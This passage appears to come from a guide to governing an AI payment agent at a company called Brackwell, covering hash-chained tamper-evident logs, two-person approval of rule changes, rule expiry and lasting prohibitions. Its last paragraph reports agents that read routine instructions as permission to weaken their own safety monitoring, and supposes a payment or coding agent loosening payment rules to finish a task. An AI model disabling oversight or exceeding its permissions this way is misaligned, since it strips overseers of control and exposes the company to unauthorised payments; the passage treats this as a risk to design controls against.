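The record is worth little if someone can quietly change "18 days" to "200 days" after the complaint. A tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code. Changing even one character of the data produces a different code, and nobody can practically find a second piece of data with the same one. If *r*ₙ is the latest record and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the code stored with the previous one, the log calculates

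*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

where *H* is the hash function. Each code depends on every earlier record. Someone who alters the foundry's record would have to recalculate its code and all the later ones to hide the change.

An administrator with control of the whole log could do that in seconds, so Brackwell should send the latest code to its outside auditor each evening. If the recalculated chain no longer produces the code the auditor received on 9 October, somebody has changed the history up to that point. Each day's records remain exposed until that evening's code is sent.

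The log can't show that a record was false when the software wrote it. It also omits any payment that bypassed the gateway, so someone still has to compare the log with the bank statement. Reviewers who sample the recorded decisions can find bad rules but not missing ones.

### Who may change a rule

One bad change to a rule can authorise thousands of bad payments, so Brackwell could require each change to go through these steps.

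1. The author writes the change in ordinary words and in code, and gives a reason and an expiry date.
2. Software replays past requests and lists the ones that the new version would decide differently.
3. Somebody else approves the change after reading that list. If the change loosens limits on a department's spending, the approver comes from outside the department.
4. Software installs exactly the version that the approver saw, gives it a number and records both names.

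One person should be able to tighten a rule in an emergency, but loosening it again should require two people, as with stopping and restarting an agent.

Expiry dates deal with rules that nobody remembers. If Brackwell had allowed the 12% fuel surcharge for only six months, the rule's owner would have had to look at the price of diesel before renewing it. With 60 rules that each last a year, the owners would review about five a month in total. When a permission expires, requests that depended on it should go to a person, so that work doesn't stop.

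Prohibitions, however, should stay in force after their review dates. If the ban on paying recently changed accounts expired at midnight, the payment agent could start sending money to those accounts a minute later. When a review is late, the software should remind the prohibition's owner, and then the owner's manager.

The same controls have to cover the data that rules depend on. Someone who can add a company to the approved-supplier list can authorise payments to it without changing the rule, and someone who can edit the date of a bank change can bypass the 14-day wait.

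Agents may suggest changes and a model may draft them, but no agent should be able to install one. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. A Brackwell manager who tells an agent to "clear the backlog of held payments" could get a similar result if the agent can edit the rule holding them. The agent's account should not be able to change the rules, the supplier list, the log or the gateway. The same restriction should cover any coding agent that maintains Brackwell's payment software, since it might otherwise loosen a rule while trying to fix a slow one.
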